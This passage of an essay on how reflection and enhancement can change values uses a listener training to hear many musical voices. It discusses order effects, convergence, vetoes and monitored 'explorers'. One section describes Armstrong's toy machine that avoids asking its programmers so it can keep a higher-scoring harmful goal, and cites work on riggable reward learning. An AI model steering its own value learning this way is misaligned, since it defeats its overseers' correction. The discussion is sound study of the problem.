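Carlsmith points out in a 2021 essay that the course of an ordinary life often depends on chance events. You meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is into cryptocurrency, and before long you have moved to Delaware with her, are reading Seneca and have libertarian friends. He suspects the same could happen to an improved self. Even if that self eventually learns every fact, reads every novel and has every experience, the order could determine where it ends up, because the first novel may change how it reads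 the second. How it settles conflicts among its own desires might also depend on the weather or on what it had for breakfast.

The order in which people consider moral cases affects even professional philosophers. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person or, in another version, pushes a man into its path. People tend to judge diverting it more harshly if they have just considered pushing the man. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that order influenced philosophers' judgements about moral cases about as much as other people's. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports that giving philosophers time to reflect did not reduce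 the effects.

These experiments used puzzles, and such effects might fade over years of study. But the result about principles suggests how they could last. If Mara starts with music in which the voices imitate one another, she might conclude that all good music does this, and then judge every later piece that doesn't to be a failure.

A settled and consistent view would not prove that she had escaped such accidents. Philosophers say a person is in reflective equilibrium when she has adjusted her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community in which every member was guaranteed to reach one, and found that it was still surprisingly hard for the community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

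Differences may also grow as people reflect further. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people would come to agree about the best future, compares reflection to walking. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. To agree about the best future, even two people who came to believe that only happiness matters would have to agree on which experiences are best, including some that nobody has had yet. Forethought sees little reason to expect such agreement if there are no facts about value independent of what people think. Agreement among listeners at eight voices would therefore be only weak evidence that they would agree at two hundred.

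### What would agreement show?

If several people like Mara take different routes and all praise the music, their verdict probably doesn't depend on one teacher's habits or on hearing Bach before jazz. But their agreement is weaker evidence that the music is good if the routes have a lot in common. For example, if the same AI chose everyone's exercises, their agreement may be little better evidence than one person's verdict.

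Suppose there is a 10% chance that the music is as good as the AI says, and that each route leads people to praise it 80% of the time if it is that good and 30% of the time if it isn't. If three independent routes all lead to praise, the chance that the AI is right rises to about 68%.

Now add a 10% risk that something common to all the routes would make everyone praise the music whatever it was like. The probabilities that all *n* routes end in praise are then

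if the claim is true: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ

if it is false: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3ⁿ

Praise from three routes now raises the chance only to about 33%. If all twenty routes end in praise, the chance is about 11%, hardly higher than at the start. Even wonderful music would please all twenty independent listeners only about 1% of the time, so a shared influence is the more likely explanation. Praise from sixteen of the twenty would be far better evidence, because in this example a shared influence would have led all twenty to praise the music. Unanimous praise would be less suspicious if good music pleased nearly every competent listener, but Mara doesn't know that it does.

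Carlsmith worries that an idea could take over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever they did to avoid it, and still be in some sense wrong. Forethought likewise suggests that some ideas may be so potent that anyone who considers them will probably adopt them, and that such ideas may also discourage further change. The bliss machine could have this effect on every chain that included it. For each powerful influence, such as a particular implant, Mara should therefore want some routes that leave it out, so she can see whether they reach the same verdict.

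### What if the routes disagree?

Listeners might disagree about the music even if it is worthwhile. One may have misheard it, which checking the score could reveal. Or they may care about the same things but use their abilities differently. *Bounded Morality* (2026) argues that people with the same values can disagree about moral questions because their capacity to reason is limited, and some use it to consider more individuals while others trace consequences further. Similarly, one enhanced Mara might follow all two hundred voices for a few seconds at a time, while another follows twenty from beginning to end. They should agree more once each has learned the other's way of listening. If each can explain exactly what the other hears and they still disagree, they probably want different things from music.

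Mara could still rely on whatever the routes have in common. Carlsmith thinks hardly any plausible improved version of him would want to eat bricks or torture cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him even if those versions disagree about much else. If every enhanced Mara prefers the real piece to the shuffled one, but only half of them prefer it to an evening of songs, there is probably something worth hearing in it, but she could not justifiably conclude that it is among the best things a life can contain.

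On a theory like Lewis's, persistent disagreement might mean there is no definite answer to whether the music is already one of Mara's values, because different ideal conditions would give different answers. One could argue that she should act as if the routes converge anyway, since if they diverge, no destination is better than another. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that this makes sense only for someone whose values are still unformed. Mara already loves her sister, and giving that up for a destination she reached by accident would be a real loss.

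### Choosing convenient values

Even if each route is acceptable, Mara may choose between them for a bad reason. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes this problem in a machine that learns its values while acting on them. The machine assigns equal probability to two possibilities, that it ought to bake cakes and that it ought to cause deaths, and it can produce either one cake or three deaths. It can ask its programmers which is right, and it predicts that they will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain undecided, cause three deaths and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

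A person could do something similar without noticing. Suppose Mara thinks it equally likely that songs or counterpoint should matter more to her. She would rate her life 6 if she became a lover of songs and 9 if she became a lover of counterpoint, because the AI can compose as much counterpoint as she likes. An impartial course would be equally likely to convince her either way, so her expected rating is 7.5. A second course turns everyone who takes it into a lover of counterpoint. If she only wants the highest rating, she will take the second course, even though it can't help her find out what should matter to her.

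Armstrong proposes a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For any action *a* and any set of values *u*,

average future confidence that *u* is right, given *a* = present confidence that *u* is right

The impartial course satisfies the rule because Mara's confidence in counterpoint is equally likely to rise from 0.5 to 1 or fall to 0. The other course always raises it to 1, so she can predict the direction before she enrols.

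She could still evade this version of the rule. Suppose she waits to see whether concerts of songs or of counterpoint will be cheaper next year, and then takes a course that makes her love the cheaper kind. If she now thinks each is equally likely to be cheaper, her average future confidence is still 0.5, but the prices will determine her values. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact, including the prices, though he admits this may be too strict to be useful.

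Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process "unriggable" if the learner cannot steer it towards goals that are easier to achieve. They call it "uninfluenceable" if it works by learning facts about the environment, and show that any such process is also unriggable. Training Mara to hear what is in a score comes close to being uninfluenceable, because the notes don't depend on what she wants them to be. Training that shapes what she cares about is riskier, because there may be no independent fact to learn.

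A simple precaution is to list acceptable next steps and choose one at random. Armstrong also describes a machine whose scores are adjusted to compensate for any change in its values, so that it gains nothing by preventing or encouraging one. Nobody can adjust Mara's satisfaction so precisely, but she could at least pay her teachers and the AI's maker the same amount whatever she decides about the music.

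### Going back, and being stopped

Mara could follow eight voices for a month, return to four, and then say whether she wants to go on. This would catch enthusiasm that ends when the change is reversed, and limit the harm from a bad step. But she might remember loving the music without remembering why. A craving could also outlast the change, as it might for someone who had just left the bliss machine.

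The Mara with eight voices might also refuse to go back, and it would be wrong for surgeons to force her. Steps that end by themselves, such as a month's use of an AI or an implant that switches itself off, would avoid this. She would then need to decide again whether to continue. Training doesn't end as completely, because she can stop practising but can't choose to forget what she has learned.

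Another safeguard is to keep an unchanged version of the person from an earlier stage and give her a veto. If someone could copy the original Mara, the copy could compare every later stage with herself and notice slow drift that comparisons between neighbouring stages would miss. For now, Mara's sister could do part of this job, using a list Mara wrote before she started of things she does not want to lose.

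The copy would still hear a railway station, though. A later Mara who had discovered something wonderful would baffle her as much as one who had gone wrong in some exotic way. Suppose that out of 100 chains, 10 lead to a real good that the original person cannot understand, 60 go wrong in ways that baffle her just as much, and 30 go wrong in ways she can recognise, such as neglecting her sister. If she vetoes everything that baffles her as well as every recognisable harm, she stops all 100 chains, including the 10 good ones. If she vetoes only recognisable harms, the 10 good chains survive, but so do 60 bad ones.

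People would probably use the broader veto often. Forethought suspects that many people today would find more reflective versions of themselves undesirably alien. It also asks us to imagine explaining to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE why online privacy matters. A priest with a veto might well have blocked laws to protect it, and not out of stupidity.

The best compromise is probably to let the person at the earlier stage stop the chain over losses she understands, but only delay it over changes that baffle her. Others could use the delay to investigate. This would let some mistakes through, so it suits small, reversible steps better than permanent surgery.

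### Watching the explorers

Sending several people by different routes helps to catch judgments that merely reflect the order of the steps. Carlsmith imagines a more ambitious version with ghostly copies of himself. One copy explores an unfamiliar experience or changes its own mind, while a crowd of others supports it, questions it and watches for signs that it is going wrong. The copies who stay behind know what the explorer was like before, and they can send others in different directions.

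Supervisors would find it difficult to learn from the explorer without being captured by the same idea. A reader of the essay suggested locking several explorers in a room and having them write down their conclusions. A supervisor would read these only if every explorer denied having come across a dangerous idea and passed a lie-detector test on that denial. But an explorer captured by such an idea might sincerely believe it was harmless, and so pass even a perfect test.

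Questions with known answers provide evidence that doesn't depend on the listener's sincerity. Mara's trainers could change a note in the sixth voice and ask her what is wrong, or ask her to tell a real piece from a shuffled one. They could also mix in music that every competent listener thinks is dull. These tests would detect poor hearing and indiscriminate praise, but a listener who hears perfectly and has come to care only about counterpoint would pass them all.

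To keep one AI from steering the result, the assistants should come from different makers and choose their exercises separately. Even then, they might share a bias if they had learned from much the same recordings and books. Forethought notes that people who rely on differently trained AI advisers may diverge even if they started very similar. A disagreement between two listeners might therefore come from their assistants, and having the listeners swap assistants halfway through would help show whether it did.

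Fixed stopping points keep Mara from continuing out of habit. Someone searching for a better flat can stop when the likely gain no longer justifies the effort, but Mara, like Gandhi with his pills, can't leave that decision to her later selves, who may value the gain differently. She should agree in advance when to stop and what she must show before continuing. A stopping date can't prevent earlier harm, and it will sometimes interrupt a chain that is going well, but a delay of a few months usually matters little.

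| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Possible today with training and AI assistance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible steps, with a report after return | Enthusiasm that ends with the change; lasting harm | Cravings that persist; reasons she can no longer remember | Yes with AI assistance; only partly with training |
| Unchanged earlier stage with a veto | Slow drift and losses she can recognise | The difference between a baffling good and a baffling mistake | Partly, with a relative and a written list |
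| Different routes | Accidents of order; one teacher's influence | Anything that affects every route | Yes with several people, but not with copies |
| Copies who supervise an explorer | Changes the explorer doesn't notice | Ideas that also capture the supervisors | Partly, with friends in place of copies |
| Questions with known answers | Poor hearing and indiscriminate praise | Accurate hearing combined with distorted values | Yes |
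| Independent assistants | One AI's bias or stake in the result | Biases they share | Yes, though they may not be fully independent |
| Fixed stopping points | Going on out of habit or eagerness | Harm before the next stop | Yes |
| Next step chosen by lot | Steering towards convenient values | A biased list of steps | Yes |

### A trial for Mara

Mara could try most of these checks in a year without any surgery. Suppose she and 99 other volunteers can each follow about four voices and aim to follow six. Before anyone starts, the AI that told her about the two hundred voices ranks twenty unfamiliar six-voice pieces from best to worst. The organisers seal the ranking, and neither that AI nor its maker has any further part in the trial.

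Eighty volunteers, including Mara, take lessons. Half begin with a human teacher and switch to a different company's AI after six months, and the other half do the reverse. Within each half, some start with Renaissance choral music and the rest with new pieces. The organisers assign these orders by lot. The remaining twenty volunteers hear the same music equally often but have no lessons, to show the effect of familiarity alone. Nobody hears the twenty ranked pieces until the end.

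By the end, all eighty will have had the same lessons in one of four orders, so the trial tests for the kind of path dependence that Carlsmith describes. With forty people on each side of a comparison, it would usually detect an average difference of about 0.6 standard deviations but could easily miss a smaller one. It can show how order affects people like Mara, but not what Mara herself would have thought if she had taken the lessons in a different order.

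Every three months, the lessons and the AI's help stop for two weeks. During that break, the volunteers find altered notes in unfamiliar scores by ear and decide whether they want to continue. Each has given a friend or relative a list of things she doesn't want to lose, such as regular evenings with her sister. That person can pause her lessons for a month if she is losing one of them, but not because the music sounds dull.

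The lessons end after a year, whatever anyone wants by then. Six weeks later, all the volunteers, including those who dropped out, rate the twenty pieces and shuffled versions of them without knowing which are which. The organisers open the AI's ranking only after the volunteers have finished rating.

Mara would benefit most from knowing whether the volunteers who learned to hear six voices agree with the AI's ranking more than the untaught listeners do. If so, and if they also prefer the real pieces to the shuffled ones, the AI can probably recognise qualities in music that people notice only after training, and Mara might reasonably try for a seventh voice. If the four orders produced very different ratings, she should first find out why. If the AI's ranking is no better than chance at six voices, she can go back to singing with her friends, because she has little reason to trust its judgments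 about two hundred.
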